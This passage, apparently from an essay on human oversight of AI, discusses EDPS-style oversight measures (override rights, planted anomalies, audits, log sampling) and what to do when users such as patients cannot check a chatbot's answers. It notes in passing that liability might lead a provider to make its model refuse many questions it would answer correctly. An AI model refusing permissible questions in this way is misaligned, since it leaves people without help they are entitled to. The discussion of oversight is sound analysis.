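| Expertise | List of skills for each role | |
| Critical awareness | | Tests of people's decisions without the system; rotation between tasks |
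| Authority | Task descriptions that mention overriding; a rule that operators may halt the system without reprisal | |
| Time | Workload limits; rest periods after demanding decisions | No other tasks during oversight |
| Interface | | Usability tests; measured reaction times; accessible override buttons; masking of unneeded personal data |
| Audits | | Analysis of all overrides; internal and independent audits |
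| Vigilance | | Planted anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded |
| Sampling | | Review of a set share of logs, such as 10%, with different kinds of outcome |

The items in the middle column have some value. An officer whose task description says she may override the system is in a stronger position when her manager complains. But a written right to halt the system is not a real option if everyone knows that using it ends careers.

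An office can also carry out many of the other items without learning whether its overseers do their job well. For example, it can hold a course that overseers ignore or display a confidence score they don't understand. The most direct evidence comes from planting anomalies, testing overseers without the system, and measuring how oversight affects decisions. Audits and samples can add to this evidence if the auditors work out the right decision independently.

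The EDPS sets no pass mark for any of these. It allows planted anomalies only where they don't harm operators' performance or affect the people concerned. It also notes that an update can make earlier training obsolete, but the corresponding item only requires the office to reassess its oversight procedure. An obvious addition would be to retest the overseers.

### When the user cannot reasonably oversee

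For some tasks, no user can oversee an AI effectively with reasonable effort. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can safely take two medicines together. She can't judge the answer herself, and if she asks a pharmacist, she no longer needs the chatbot. Better training or a bonus would not change this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

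Mitchell and colleagues object that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to double-check AI output but give them almost no means to do so. They want developers to add pauses at important moments and screens that help users regain an overview of the work. They also want employers to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. These proposals make sense for a programmer or a welfare officer, but they don't help a patient who never had the relevant skills.

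The objection doesn't apply to everything people use chatbots for. Many answers are much easier to check than to produce, such as a quotation from a document the user has open, and others do little harm if they are wrong. The objection is strongest when checking an answer takes as much work as doing the task and the harm from a mistake is hard to undo.

In such cases, an organisation can limit what the model is used for. A hospital might let a model draft appointment letters but not recommend doses. This prevents the model's dosing errors without relying on anyone to notice them, but it also gives up the model's correct recommendations. That may be a real loss for a patient who can't easily reach a doctor or pharmacist.

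Specialists could review the answers instead. Faas and colleagues distinguish experts in the subject from oversight experts, whom an organisation trains to detect AI failures. Specialists would have better epistemic access than the patient and could notice patterns across many users. But the radiologists' results show that experts also follow wrong suggestions. Specialists' time is also limited. Reviewing 1% of a million answers at five minutes each would take 833 hours, and the other 99% would reach patients unchecked.

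The law could also hold the provider responsible for harm. The provider sees many conversations, so it knows much more than any one user about where its model fails, and it can correct a weakness for everyone at once. Liability would give it a financial reason to find and correct such weaknesses. But compensation comes only after the harm, a patient may struggle to prove that the answer caused it, and a cautious provider might make its model refuse many questions it would have answered correctly.

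It still makes more sense to hold the provider responsible than the patient, who lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues say responsibility requires. A provider that claims its users will catch errors could be required to prove it by planting errors in answers to a sample of volunteers and publishing how many the volunteers find.
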